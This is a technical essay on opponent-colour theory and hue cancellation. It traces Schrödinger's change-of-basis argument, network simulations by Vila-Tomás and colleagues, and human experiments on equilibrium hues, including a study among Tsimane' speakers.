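Thirty years before the cancellation experiment, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger derived curves of this kind from matching data. In *Über das Verhältnis der Vierfarben- zur Dreifarbentheorie* ("On the relation of the four-colour theory to the three-colour theory", 1925), he argued that Helmholtz's and Hering's theories are formally related by a "bloße Transformation der Variablen", a mere change of variables. He did not think the mathematics was deep, but he knew of no one who had stated the point clearly, and he believed the dispute would have gone differently if someone had.

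He suspected that the names of the theories had helped to hide it, because "three colours" and "four colours" sound like different numbers of variables. Hering's theory has three variables, as Helmholtz's does, because its four colours are the ends of two axes and white adds the third variable.

Schrödinger started from Arthur König's colour triangle, which has a primary red, green and blue at its corners and white at its centre. A light's position in the triangle represents the proportions of its three coordinates, x₁ (red), x₂ (green) and x₃ (blue). Each coordinate is proportional to the light's distance from one side of the triangle and changes sign across that side. No real light lies outside König's triangle, so no real light has a negative coordinate. Schrödinger then drew a new triangle with two of its sides passing through white. Real lights lie on both sides of these two lines, so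 two of the new coordinates are positive for some lights and negative for others.

He ran one line through white and the blue primary and the other through white and the red primary. For the third side he used a line on which brightness is zero. With brightness measurements by the Viennese physicist Franz Exner, this gave

green minus red: 0.685(x₂ − x₁)
blue minus yellow: 0.960(x₃ − x₂)
brightness: 1.685x₁ + 1.274x₂ + 0.040x₃.

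The first two have the same form as Judd's X − Y and Y − Z because white has equal coordinates in both cases. On a plane through white and one coordinate axis, the difference between the other two coordinates is therefore zero.

According to *The Helmholtz legacy in color metrics*, a history of Schrödinger's colour theory, Exner worked on colour from 1902 until nearly the end of his life, largely to defend the three-colour theory against Hering's supporters. But his measurements helped Schrödinger give Hering's theory a quantitative form.

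Schrödinger then compared the zero crossings of the new curves with the usual wavelengths for Hering's unique hues:

| Hue | Hering's unique hue | Crossing from König's curves |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 575 nm | 577 nm |
| Green | 495 nm | 497 nm |
| Blue | 472 nm | 469 nm |

The two sets of figures agree to within the accuracy of either. The algebra does not require this agreement, since it allows lines through white in any direction. If König's primaries were the true receptor responses, the agreement would link the unique hues directly to the receptors.

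That link has not held up. Schrödinger described König's choice of blue primary as fairly conventional, because blindness to blue occurred almost only in badly diseased eyes, which made precise experiments difficult. Along his line through white and blue, only the blue coordinate changes relative to the other two. Webster described the corresponding line for the S cones as missing both unique blue and unique yellow. Schrödinger's transformation still works with modern cone responses, but the two lines that fit the unique hues are no longer the lines through the receptor primaries.

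Hering's theory contained no numbers, so Schrödinger was free to choose any curve that had the right sign in each part of the spectrum. He showed that the same freedom extended to a dispute about brightness. Hering's school held that red and yellow have a brightening effect of their own and that green and blue have a darkening one. Schrödinger pointed out that a second change of coordinates, with two freely chosen constants, would build this effect into the equations. Reversing the signs of the constants would build in the opposite effect, which also had its supporters.

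Some claims do fail the test. Hering's school had originally identified the white response with the eye's sensitivity in twilight, which peaks near 505 nm. A change of coordinates can only produce weighted sums of König's three curves, and all three are fairly low at that wavelength. Schrödinger tried to fit the twilight curve at three points and got absurd coefficients, which made the sum strongly negative elsewhere. A curve that linear recoding can't reproduce must involve something beyond the three daylight responses, in this case a fourth receptor, the rods. Weighted sums easily reproduce the red-green and yellow-blue valence curves, so those curves reveal little about what lies behind the receptors.

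Schrödinger thought it very likely that the two theories describe different stages of vision, with the retina working with three colours and a later stage working with Hering's pairs, as the physiologist Johannes von Kries had proposed. But he stressed that his result did not depend on this. A change of coordinates also does not explain why yellow looks like a simple colour and not like a mixture of red and green. Schrödinger guessed that the reason was evolutionary. In his account, the earliest eyes only registered light, which survives as the sensation of white. This later split into blue and yellow, and yellow then split into red and green without losing its simple appearance. He admitted that no strict quantitative method could prove this.

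## Hue cancellation by networks that leave their input unchanged

The algebra predicts opponent curves for any system whose task is to match lights to a grey, whether or not the system has an opponent code. Vila-Tomás and colleagues, at the University of Valencia, unexpectedly found the same result while checking whether artificial networks share basic properties of human vision. Some networks with a markedly non-human colour code gave human-like curves in hue cancellation.

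They considered two explanations. Hypothesis A was that training had made the networks human-like. For example, learning to judge image quality might also produce human colour vision. Hypothesis B was that the experiment itself forces the result, through the choice of cancelling lights and the rules of light mixture. To decide between them, they ran the experiment on an identity network, which has nothing to learn. It takes three numbers at each point of an image and returns the same three, so training can't explain its curves.

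### Cancellation as minimisation

Write R′(E) for the network's response to a light E. Let W be the grey reference, Eλ the test light, and E475, E500, E580 and E700 the four cancelling lights, which have the wavelengths that observer H used in 1955. The task is to find the four weights w that make this distance as small as possible:

|R′(W) − R′(Eλ + w475·E475 + w500·E500 + w580·E580 + w700·E700)|

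The plus signs stand for physically superimposing lights, which happens before any coding. The minus sign and the bars give the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. The software keeps the network fixed and adjusts the lights, the reverse of normal training. At each step it works out how a small change in each weight would affect the distance, then changes all four weights accordingly.

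Some of the weights come out negative. Since light can't be added in negative amounts, a negative weight means adding that amount of light to the grey instead, as in colour matching. Both sides of the match can therefore end up coloured. For example, suppose the test light is one unit of 610 nm light and the white is (1, 1, 1), with the CIE functions from the earlier numerical example. One solution adds 0.54 units of 475 nm light and 1.61 units of 500 nm light to the test light, and 0.10 units of 580 nm light to the white. The two sides then match, but both are a slightly yellowish white.

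Ordinary digital images can't represent a pure spectral light, so Vila-Tomás and colleagues used a band 10 nm wide, with a peak 30 times as high as the equal-energy background beneath it. Because the background covers the whole spectrum, it carries roughly 35% to 55% of the energy, depending on how one defines the width of the band. This makes the lights much paler than those used in 1955. The difference doesn't matter in linear coordinates, because adding white to a light leaves its red-green and yellow-blue values unchanged.

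### Three codes, one pair of curves

The study has seven experiments:

| Experiment | System | Cancelling lights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | identity network, digital RGB input | 475, 500, 580, 700 nm |
| 2 | identity network, LMS input | 475, 500, 580, 700 nm |
| 3 | identity network, opponent input | 475, 500, 580, 700 nm |
| 4–6 | the same three networks | many other sets |
| 7 | algebra, with no network | many other sets, more finely spaced |

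Digital RGB is the code computers use to store a pixel's colour. Its three sensitivities are broad, overlapping and positive throughout, like those of the cones, but they have different shapes. It also compresses high values. The opponent input follows Jameson and Hurvich's model, with one achromatic and two colour channels. Experiment 3 is therefore the only one in which any unit carries a red-green signal.

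Each of the three networks produced a red-green and a yellow-blue curve, and Vila-Tomás and colleagues found the three pairs remarkably similar to one another and to the human curves of 1955.

Experiments 2 and 3 were almost bound to agree, because all one-to-one codes give the same perfect matches. Digital RGB is also one-to-one for lights within its range. The agreement shows that the software worked and confirms a result that could have been proved in advance. It is still a complete counterexample, because someone who saw only the two experiments' curves could not tell which network had the red-green unit.

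The procedure differs from the human one in several ways, which Vila-Tomás and colleagues consider minor. Their software adjusts four weights at once, while H and J adjusted one light at a time. Vila-Tomás and colleagues argue that after removing one hue, the observer could go on to remove the other and reach grey. They also point out that a person already has an idea of grey, whereas a network needs a reference, such as a flat spectrum or the average of many natural images. But H and J stopped when they judged that a single hue had gone, and the simulation includes no such judgement.

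### Four weights, three equations

A perfect match requires three numbers to agree, and the software has four weights to do it with. One degree of freedom is left over. With the CIE functions, one unit of 475 nm light plus 2.2 units of 580 nm light match 3.8 units of 500 nm light plus about 186 units of 700 nm light. Adding any multiple of this recipe to the weights, with the two sides counted in opposite directions, leaves the match as it was. For the 610 nm test light, these two sets of weights are therefore equally perfect:

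| Cancelling light | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 475 nm | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 500 nm | 1.61 | 1.22 |
| 580 nm | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| 700 nm | 0 | −18.6 |

The weight of the yellow light even changes sign. So the four individual weights don't measure anything in the network, and the set the software returns depends on the starting weights and how it updates them. Plain gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero ends at the set with the smallest sum of squares, which here is almost exactly the first one. It would end at that set in both LMS and the opponent code, because a change of basis doesn't alter which combinations of lights cancel out. This is a second reason to expect experiments 2 and 3 to agree.

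Vila-Tomás and colleagues call the final matches close to perfect in the main text of their preprint, but they are a little more cautious in the appendix. The networks did not reach the absolute minimum, though the remaining differences were small compared with the initial ones.

### From four weights to two curves

Turning four weights into two curves is fairly easy for yellow and blue. The 475 and 580 nm lights are approximately complementary, so a suitable mixture of them is grey. Raising both weights in the proportions of that mixture leaves the hue the same, so it should not change the yellow-blue value. If one weight rises and the other falls, both changes shift the hue in the same direction, so their effects should add. The yellow-blue value is therefore roughly a difference between the two weights.

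Green and red are harder, because the complement of 500 nm light is a purple, which no single wavelength can produce. Mixing 500 nm with 700 nm light gives a pale yellow at best. Vila-Tomás and colleagues describe two solutions. They can replace the grey with that yellow, which looks neither reddish nor greenish, and count the two weights against each other as before. Jameson and Hurvich did much the same when they asked only for the red or green to disappear. Alternatively, they can define a magenta, mixed from the 475 and 700 nm lights, that is complementary to 500 nm, and calculate how much of it the blue and red weights amount to. The software never adjusts this magenta, which is used only in the calculation. Because this method uses the blue weight in both curves, they subtract from the red-green curve the part already counted in the yellow-blue curve.

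This step can make the result depend on the leftover degree of freedom. The 475 and 580 nm lights make white in nearly equal amounts, so we can take the difference of their weights as the yellow-blue value. In the table above, this value is 0.64 for the first set and 0.52 for the second, although both mixtures match perfectly. The values differ because 700 nm light is slightly yellow, and a formula with only two of the four weights leaves that yellow out. A formula that counted the yellow or blue in all four lights would give the same value for both sets.

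A second problem is that the formula printed in the appendix multiplies each weight by the amount of that light in the neutral mixture. It should divide by that amount, so that the mixture counts as zero. The error hardly matters for blue and yellow, because the amounts are nearly equal, but it could matter a lot for green and red, because at equal energy the neutral mixture needs about 43 times as much 700 nm light as 500 nm light. Neither problem answers the objection to the traditional reading of the human curves, because the algebra gives the right shapes without any of these steps, but both make the simulated curves weaker evidence than the algebra.

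The last step is to scale the height of each curve to best fit the human data, so any error that Vila-Tomás and colleagues report is what remains after this scaling.

### Other lights

Experiments 4 to 6 repeat the simulation with cancelling lights that differ from the classical ones. The researchers choose two wavelengths some distance apart and use their complementaries as the third and fourth lights, even where a complementary is a purple. They calculate the mean squared error between the resulting curves and those of Jameson and Hurvich, and for each network they map this error against the first wavelength and the distance to the second. Every point on a map takes 50 minimisations, one for each test wavelength, so the grid is coarse. The researchers also run the classical lights, which fall between the grid points.

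Experiment 7 computes the same kind of map with the change-of-basis formula, which is fast enough to sample the spectrum finely. In one version, the new colour axes point towards the chosen lights. In the other, they are also at right angles to white, so that they carry less information about brightness.

The maps from the formula have two clear minima, which are the same set of lights in a different order and match the classical choice. They also have shallower minima elsewhere, which stand out more in the version with axes at right angles to white. The network maps have the same general structure, but the error rises faster away from the low-error regions.

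Vila-Tomás and colleagues state in their abstract that the classical lights give the most human-like result. In the text, they acknowledge that the deepest minimum lies at a different point on some of the network maps, but add that the difference is always very small. It would be accurate to say that the most human-like result occurs at or near the classical lights.

Any linear code should fit the human curves well with the classical lights. Apart from the 700 nm red, those lights are the unique hues at which the human curves cross zero, so lights that put the crossings elsewhere must fit worse. Jameson and Hurvich did not choose the classical lights by luck, although Vila-Tomás and colleagues call the selection "fortunate".

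The maps show that the choice of lights changes the shape of the networks' curves a great deal, while the choice of code hardly changes it. They can't show that a person's curves would change in the same way, because they contain no human measurements with the other lights. If the person's equilibrium lights behave linearly, only the scale of the curves would change.

### What the authors conclude about opponent colours and unique hues

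Vila-Tomás and colleagues favour hypothesis B. They conclude that the cancellation curves are a by-product of the receptors and a very specific choice of lights, and do not reveal the code used at later stages. They are firmest on the narrower point that the classical curves "cannot be interpreted as a proof of the existence of opponent mechanisms".

Passing the hue cancellation test does not prove that a system has an opponent code, because a network without one passes in experiment 2. The broader claim, that the human curves contain no information about later stages, also requires that people do the same task as the networks.

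They do not deny that the brain has an opponent code, and they regard direct recordings from cells as the strongest evidence for one. They also do not think their result depends on the older complaint that human hue cancellation is only approximately linear, since the problem arises even in the LMS and opponent networks, which are linear by definition. They accept that noise in the nervous system could alter the matches, but expect moderate noise to make little difference. They leave open what would happen in an eye with only two working cone types, where colour space has fewer dimensions.

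The journal version has a section on unique hues that the preprint lacks. In it, Vila-Tomás and colleagues argue that once someone has chosen the lights, possibly using knowledge of the unique hues, the outcome does not depend on the neural architecture. They write that they are not saying the unique hues are "a by-product of the cancellation lights", and they accept that unique hues are related to the mechanisms behind perceived hue.

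They also argue that their account fits other findings on unique hues. People pick much the same unique hues with spectral lights, the broad-band colours of a display and painted chips. In the change-of-basis account, only a cancelling light's direction from white matters, and a pale light can lie in the same direction as a vivid one. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, but this does not explain why people see unique hues in these particular directions.

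The disclaimer limits the result considerably. In the simulation, the cancelling lights set the equilibrium planes, and those lights come from a human observer's unique hues. The networks therefore reproduce the human curves partly because the experimenters supplied them with human judgements.

### Networks that do change their input

Six of the seven experiments use an identity network with various input codes, and the seventh is algebraic, although the abstract mentions "a range of networks with different architectures". Where matches are perfect, the results extend to other networks that keep all distinct inputs distinct, because such networks leave perfect matches unchanged. This argument does not cover matches that remain imperfect, or networks that discard colour information.

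The trained networks that prompted the study would be a better test. For these networks, Vila-Tomás and colleagues cite a 2022 workshop paper whose title mentions tuning for segmentation, for subjective distortions and by a method called maximum differentiation. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (2026), from the same group, examines three networks that fit this description. BioMultiLayer is a four-stage model of early human vision whose parameters come mostly from experiments on people. PerceptNet has a similar layout, but its parameters come from training it to predict how bad a distorted image looks to people. Bio-U-Net shares PerceptNet's first half and was trained to divide images into labelled regions.

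The group tested each network for ten properties of human vision, beginning with its sensitivity to narrow bands of light across the spectrum. The first stage of BioMultiLayer reproduced Jameson and Hurvich's curves because its designers had built those opponent channels in. At the last stage, two channels were still opponent, but their curves had changed shape substantially. In PerceptNet, one of the two colour channels behaved like an opponent channel and the other hardly responded to anything. In Bio-U-Net, both colour channels clearly differed from human ones. *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision* (Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the same work, traces the results to a talk in June 2022, a year before the hue cancellation paper appeared in its journal.

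The three networks gave three different results, which would contradict the claim that architecture is irrelevant if the group obtained the curves by hue cancellation, but not if it read the channels directly. The paper gives both accounts. A figure caption attributes the colour curves to hue cancellation, while the text, at least for BioMultiLayer, describes reading the signed response of each channel directly. Direct reading makes more sense of the results, because it easily identifies a channel that hardly responds to any wavelength. A cancellation experiment matches the whole output, so it gives no separate result for each channel. If the group read the channels directly, the curves show each network's axes, which training can change and which matching does not reveal.

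PerceptNet and Bio-U-Net have the same architecture up to this layer but learned different things, and the group found very different sensitivities there.

Much of the paper is about this choice of readout, meaning where researchers take a signal from a network and how they turn it into a measurement. The group argues that a layer can contain the information needed for a task without being a model of how the brain does it. The retina, for example, contains all the information needed for human vision, but nobody would call it a good model of the rest of the visual system. If a complicated decoder gets a human-like answer out of a layer, the similarity to humans may come from the decoder rather than the layer.

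Whether BioMultiLayer looks human-like depends on which stage is read and which property is tested. For spectral sensitivity, its first stage was human-like and its last was not. For brightness, the group found the reverse. People see a grey patch as darker on a lighter background, and are most sensitive to differences between patches whose brightness is close to that of the background. The fourth stage reproduced both effects. The first stage reproduced only the darkening, and the group graded it non-human.

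The group also scored agreement with human data on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over the tests, BioMultiLayer scored 0.68, PerceptNet 0.26 and Bio-U-Net 0.20. BioMultiLayer's lead was statistically significant, but the difference between the other two was not. Some of the lead comes from human properties its designers built in. The group is wary of such averages, because the choice of properties is somewhat arbitrary and a curve of the wrong shape can still score well. For example, PerceptNet got full credit for the order of its red-green responses on different backgrounds, even though they were nearly straight lines and human responses are curved.

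The rule for comparing responses can also affect the results. A researcher can take the ordinary distance between two activation vectors, weight large differences more heavily, or train a classifier to decide whether two images differ. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* cites earlier work in which such choices changed a network's measured sensitivity to fine and coarse patterns, and its supplement compares six readout strategies at every layer of the three networks. The 2023 simulation used ordinary distance, and because its software stopped before reaching perfect matches, that choice may have affected the curves slightly.

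## What the human judgement of hue adds

The main reason to doubt that the network result carries over to people is the difference between matching a grey and removing a single hue, which Vila-Tomás and colleagues treat as minor. A person who stops at "neither reddish nor greenish" applies a criterion that comes from their own colour vision, and the networks had no such criterion.

### The observer's equilibrium plane

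Suppose all the lights an observer sees as neither reddish nor greenish lie in a plane through zero and the observer's white. Let h be the plane's normal, a vector perpendicular to every light in it. Then a light v is in red-green equilibrium exactly when h·v = 0, and we can choose the sign of h so that h·v is positive for reddish lights and negative for greenish ones.

Now take a reddish test light c(λ) and add an amount t of a green cancelling light g. The red disappears when

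h·(c(λ) + t g) = 0,

so that

t = −h·c(λ) / h·g.

As in the earlier formula, the cancelling light appears only in the denominator, so changing it only rescales the curve. But the observer, rather than the experimenter's blue light and white, now defines the plane, and the experiment needs no blue light.

For example, suppose an observer's plane passes through equal-energy white and a 475 nm blue, as in the earlier calculation. Cancelling the red in one unit of 610 nm orange light takes 1.63 units of 500 nm green, and cancelling the red in one unit of 440 nm violet light takes 0.85. With a 530 nm green, the amounts fall by about half, to 0.77 and 0.40, but the orange light still needs about 1.9 times as much green as the violet light.

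This again assumes that equilibrium lights stay in equilibrium when brightened or mixed. Larimer and colleagues credit Krantz's *Color measurement and color theory. II. Opponent-colors theory* (1975) with proving that the assumption is also necessary for the curve to be a linear function of the observer's colour-matching coordinates.

### When a match to grey gives the same curve

A network that matches grey finds the amounts a, b and c in v = aP1 + bP2 + cW, where P1 is the green light, P2 the blue light and W the white. Taking the dot product of each side with the observer's h gives

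h·v = a h·P1 + b h·P2 + c h·W.

If the blue light and the white both lie in the observer's equilibrium plane, the last two terms are zero. Then a = h·v / h·P1, which is the human amount with its sign reversed, and the two curves coincide. A unique blue lies in that plane by definition, so the networks appear human when tested with the classical lights.

If the blue light lies outside the plane, the result is

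a = (h·v − b h·P2) / h·P1.

The error is proportional to b, the amount of blue light in the match. Since b varies with the test wavelength, the error changes the shape of the curve as well as its scale.

To make one unit of 610 nm light look grey, an observer adds 0.63 units of the 475 nm blue and 1.63 units of the 500 nm green. If we replace the blue with a 450 nm light, which looks reddish, the observer adds 0.35 units of it and 1.89 units of green. An observer who only has to remove the red leaves the blue light off, and so adds 1.63 units of green whichever blue is available.

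Vila-Tomás and colleagues reply that after cancelling one hue, the observer could cancel the other and so reach grey. We can check this with the same numbers. After adding 1.63 units of green, the observer sees a yellowish white. The reply works if the observer then adds 475 nm blue, which removes the yellow without bringing back any red, so the observer reaches grey without changing the green light. But if the observer uses 450 nm light instead, some red comes back, and the observer has to raise the green light from 1.63 units, the setting H and J would have recorded, to 1.89.

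So the reply covers only the lights for which the two procedures agree anyway.

Exchanging the two observers' lights would distinguish between the accounts. If the cancelling lights were unique hues, J saw no red or green at 467 and 588 nm. Given H's lights, J would still have nothing to cancel at those two wavelengths, so J's red-green curve would still cross zero there. A network given H's lights instead produces crossings close to H's. The prediction for J doesn't require J's equilibrium lights to form a plane.

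### Matches and judgements of appearance

In 1960, the physiologist Giles Brindley divided reports about appearance into two classes. In Class A observations, a person reports that two stimuli look identical. Class B includes all other reports, such as that one light looks redder than another or that a light contains no red. To draw conclusions from Class A observations, we need to assume little more than that two stimuli with identical effects on the nervous system look the same. Class B observations also require an assumption about which state of the nervous system goes with which experience.

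The networks' task was Class A, apart from the small differences left when the software stopped. Hue cancellation in people is Class B, because two lights can both be in red-green equilibrium and still look different, as a pure yellow and a pure blue do. The proof that all one-to-one codes give the same perfect matches therefore doesn't apply to Hurvich and Jameson's experiments.

An identity network working on cone responses could not do H's task unless someone first gave it a rule for "neither reddish nor greenish", such as h·v = 0. A system that applies this rule computes an opponent signal, even if only at the last step before it answers. The human ability to sort lights into reddish, greenish and neither therefore implies an opponent comparison somewhere, but that comparison might occur only when the person decides what to report. The sorting alone is enough to infer the comparison,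 so the inference does not require measuring amounts of cancelling light.

Asking people to match the mixture to a grey patch beside it would turn the human task into a Class A one. Their settings would then depend on their cones and the experimenter's lights, as the networks' settings did, and would not show which lights look reddish. Comparing the mixture with a remembered grey would not have this effect, because people would still be judging appearance.

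### Testing whether the plane is flat

The algebra does not guarantee that a person's equilibrium lights form a plane. Larimer and colleagues tested this for red-green with five observers, three of whom have the authors' initials. Each observer looked for one second at a disc of light 2.6 degrees across, surrounded by darkness, and said whether it was reddish or greenish. If it seemed neither, they had to guess. Twenty seconds of darkness followed.

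The experimenters used a staircase procedure to find the equilibrium point. They might show lights of 565, 570 and 575 nm, which the observer calls greenish, and then one of 580 nm, which the observer calls reddish. They would then reverse direction. They ran several staircases at once and switched between them irregularly so that nobody could anticipate the next light.

Their first experiment tested the effect of brightness. If pure yellows lie in a flat plane through zero, making one brighter can't turn it reddish or greenish. The experimenters located each observer's equilibrium yellow and equilibrium blue at several brightness levels spanning a 10- to 100-fold range. One observer's yellow and another's blue shifted reliably, by less than 5 nm each. The other eight series of measurements showed no reliable change, and no trend was common to all observers.

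In the second experiment, the observers judged mixtures of a yellowish and a bluish light. The obvious test is to mix a pure yellow with a pure blue and ask whether the mixture looks reddish or greenish, but people's settings drift by a few nanometres from day to day, which could spoil the result. So the experimenters also fixed yellowish lights on either side of pure yellow and looked for the bluish light that would bring each mixture into equilibrium. If r(λ) is the red-green value of a light, and s and t are the amounts of the yellowish and bluish lights, linearity requires

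s·r(λ) + t·r(μ) = 0.

A slightly greenish yellow must therefore be paired with a slightly reddish blue. If the yellow is bright and the blue is dim, a small change in the yellow requires a large change in the blue.

As predicted, when the fixed light was itself in equilibrium, its partner fell within 1 or 2 nm of the wavelength from the first experiment. For each brightness ratio, the experimenters fitted a line by eye to the pairs of wavelengths, and the slopes of the 19 lines changed with the ratio as predicted. At the most extreme ratios, some observers could not always find a dim light that cancelled the bright one. The slopes also came fairly close to those of the 1955 red-green curve near 475 and 580 nm, which gives some independent support to the heights of that curve.

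For these observers, the greenness of a greenish yellow and the redness of a violet-blue trade off as amounts of a single quantity. This goes beyond colour matching, because the two could have been unrelated.

The observers needed 10 to 20 hours of practice because redness is hard to see in a bright blue light. A beginner whose true equilibrium blue is 478 nm might be unsure of everything from 460 to 485 nm and choose the middle of that range, about 472 nm. Adding yellow weakens the blue and makes the red easier to see, so the beginner's setting moves and linearity seems to fail. The experimenters did not reinforce particular answers, and they based their conclusions on four formal sessions held after practice had ended. Even so, the flat plane is a finding about trained people viewing small lights in the dark. *Linear and nonlinear opponent color coding* (1975) reports two further experiments,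 with five subjects in total, that also confirmed linearity for red-green and found that strong hues sometimes masked weak ones.

Viewing conditions also affect which light looks purely yellow. According to *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina*, it changes when the stimulus is tiny and brief. In *Opponent-process additivity—III*, Cicerone, Krantz and Larimer (1975) tested four of the same observers and found that adapting to coloured light moves the plane but mostly keeps it flat. Adapting to a dim blue light moved one observer's pure yellow by about 9 nm at every brightness. Adapting to red was the exception, because all four observers' pure yellow shifted further when the test light was dim.

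### What a flat plane implies about the nerves

If the plane is flat, any neural signal that determines red-green equilibrium must be zero on it. Larimer and colleagues used this to rule out some plausible mechanisms. Suppose each cone response is compressed by its own power before the three combine:

f = k₁Lᵖ − k₂M^q + k₃Sʳ.

Changing the brightness leaves the zero points in place only if the three powers are equal, and mixtures of equilibrium lights stay in equilibrium only if that common power is 1.

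Many other non-linear signals pass the test. The cube of h·v, for example, is zero exactly where h·v is. The same is true if two differences between cone responses are each compressed in the same way and then subtracted. The experiment therefore gives the relative cone weights at the null point, but not the size of the signal elsewhere or the number of stages that produce it.

*Colour Constancy Across the Life Span* takes the plane's normal as the cone weights of the red-green mechanism. Colour matches alone could not supply these weights. But Cicerone and colleagues warned that nobody knew how the amount of cancelling light relates to how red or green a light looks, and called this one of colour theory's most important unsolved problems.

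### Yellow-blue and other failures of linearity

The results for yellow-blue equilibrium were less tidy. In the companion study of 1975, Larimer, Krantz and Cicerone found that as the light got brighter, observers needed relatively less blue to keep a red free of yellow. Cicerone and colleagues report that all the observers showed this shift, that experiments with mixtures of reddish and greenish lights repeatedly confirmed it, and that it also appeared after adaptation to each of four colours. The shift was fairly small, but random changes in the observers' criteria are a poor explanation for a trend they all shared.

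In *Relating cone signals to color appearance*, Knoblauch and Shevell used a 0.8-degree light on a dark surround and changed the response of one cone type at a time while keeping the other two constant. Their red-green results fitted the classical theory, with L and S both opposing M. In the yellow-blue task, the S-cone signal sometimes opposed the L and M signals and sometimes added to them. No linear formula can produce this, because its S weight has a fixed sign.

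Red-green linearity also fails in some conditions. Chichilnisky and Wandell (1999), in *Trichromatic opponent color classification*, showed coloured squares for 375 milliseconds on a monitor with lit backgrounds of various colours. Three observers classified each square as red or green and as blue or yellow, and two of them also classified it as white or black. The experimenters found nearly 3,800 equilibrium points and plotted them in three dimensions to see the shape of the surface directly.

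Two observers' red-green surfaces were bent, mainly along the line of greys. The bluish and yellowish parts of each surface were roughly flat but met at an angle. In one case the point halfway between two equilibrium stimuli was more than 12 standard deviations from the measured surface, far enough for the observer to call it red every time. The third observer's surfaces were almost indistinguishable from planes. Chichilnisky and Wandell could describe the bends with a model that treats increases and decreases in cone signals separately, but they did not regard their data as strong evidence for that model.

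With a bend of this kind, the shape of the cancellation curve would depend on the choice of cancelling light. Suppose the yellowish half of the surface has normal h₁, the bluish half has normal h₂, and both halves extend to zero. Cancelling the red in an orange light leaves a yellowish white, so the amount of green needed is −(h₁·c(λ)) / (h₁·g). Cancelling the red in a violet light leaves a bluish white, so the amount is −(h₂·c(λ)) / (h₂·g). Changing the green light then multiplies the orange part of the curve by one factor and the violet part by another, which changes the relative heights of the two red lobes.

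Ayama and Ikeda took up this issue in "Dependence of the chromatic valence function on chromatic standards" (1989), where the standards are the cancelling lights. Vila-Tomás and colleagues cite the paper among studies in which linearity is only approximate. They also cite it, along with 1978 work by Ingling and colleagues, for the separate problem that cancellation gives larger values than other methods in some parts of the spectrum. Ingling and colleagues had compared cancellation with direct matching for red-green. Independence from the cancelling light is therefore a good approximation for red-green under the 1974 conditions, but not a general law of human vision.

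These failures don't affect the networks' counterexample, but they count against the stronger claim that human curves contain no information about later stages. A change of basis can't bend a surface, so if an observer's equilibrium surface is bent, something after the absorption of light must have bent it, and careful cancellation measurements could reveal that.

### Whether the hue names build in the answer

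The observer judges where red-green equilibrium lies, but the experimenter chooses red and green as the hues to ask about. Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, object that the cancellation task "begs the question", because it defines red, green, blue and yellow as the colours into which all others must divide. They accept that the experiments confirm some kind of opponent coding, but in their view the experiments can't exclude a system based on other complementary colours or on more than two axes.

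The algebra supports this objection. If the lights that look neither orange nor teal form a plane through white, cancelling orange and teal will also give a curve with both positive and negative values. The instructions determine which planes are measured, and only then does the human judgement fix the position of each one.

Bosten and Boehm (2014) tested other hue names with hue scaling, in which people rate how much of each named hue a colour contains. According to Conway and colleagues, people rated the proportions of teal, purple, orange and lime as reliably as those of red, green, yellow and blue. Reliable ratings therefore can't show that Hering's four hues are the elements of colour vision. The result does not refute his argument from exclusion, though, because a person could rate teal and orange consistently without finding that they exclude each other as red and green do.

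Werner and Bieber (1997) defend the four names as both necessary and sufficient for describing hue, and cite cancellation as especially important evidence. It supports sufficiency to some extent, since removing red or green and then yellow or blue leaves a light with no hue. But any two different planes through the line of whites intersect along that line, so removing two other pairs of hues would also leave white. Cancellation therefore can't show that the four names are necessary. In *Why bother about opponency?*, Mausfeld (1997) goes further and argues that no natural classification of colours into unique hues existed before the theory. In his view, ideas about colour coding have changed how people describe what they see.

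Larimer and colleagues denied that their task was colour naming. Their observers applied "reddish" and "greenish" to lights that at first looked entirely yellow, blue or white, which is not how people ordinarily use those words. Larimer and colleagues also showed how much the form of the question matters. In a 1965 study by Boynton and Gordon, people named the colours of flashes, and the blue that got equal scores for red and green fell at 465, 474 and 470 nm for the three observers. When the flashes were ten times brighter, it moved to 463, 462 and 463 nm. Larimer and colleagues suspected that people choosing colour names miss a little red in a strong blue, but can still detect it when they must answer "reddish" or "greenish".

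The set of colours people choose from also affects their judgement. In *Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices*, people chose unique hues from two sets that differed in which hues were more vivid. Their choices for all four unique hues moved towards the more vivid colours. The human criterion therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of stimuli. This effect is quite different from the one in the networks, which had no criterion to shift.

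### A test among Tsimane' speakers

If the four hues come from the visual system, people who never learned to treat them as primary colours should make the same judgements. Conway and colleagues tested this with the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon, whose language has a word close to "red" and words that cover green and blue, but no consistent word for yellow.

Conway and colleagues call the test a version of hue cancellation, though participants chose painted chips instead of adjusting a light. They relied on Mollon and Jordan's argument that choosing the colours that are neither reddish nor greenish gives equivalent information. Each participant saw 30 chips, from reds through oranges, yellows and browns to greens. The researchers first asked for a green chip and a red one, and then for the chip that was least green and least red, "neither green nor red". They then asked most participants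 whether the chosen chip was red or green, and repeated the main question if the answer was yes.

The 21 English speakers mostly picked from a few yellow chips. The 58 Tsimane' speakers' choices were spread over a much larger part of the array, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). Of the Tsimane' speakers, 31 also spoke Spanish and so had the word *amarillo*, "yellow", but their choices did not differ reliably from those of the other 27. Conway and colleagues concluded that having a word for yellow does not explain the English speakers' agreement, and suggested that early teaching about primary colours might. But the bilingual speakers had learned Spanish at about age 12 on average, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of learning the word in early childhood.

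The researchers also checked whether the two groups meant the same by red and green. The groups had the same most common choice for the best red chip and for the best green chip, although only 42% of the Tsimane' chose that green, compared with 90% of the English speakers. Nine of the 40 Tsimane' participants, but none of the English speakers, chose as "neither" a chip they had earlier called red or green. The groups still differed when those nine were excluded (p = 0.013).

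These checks establish that participants knew which chips were red and which were green, but not that everyone was looking for a trace of red or green. An orange chip is not red in the everyday sense, so someone could sincerely choose it and answer "no" to both follow-up questions, even though Hering would say that it contains red. The observers in 1974 practised judging traces for hours. Because the researchers recorded one final choice per person, we can't tell whether the Tsimane' have stable equilibrium colours that differ from person to person, or whether the same person would have chosen differently a minute later.

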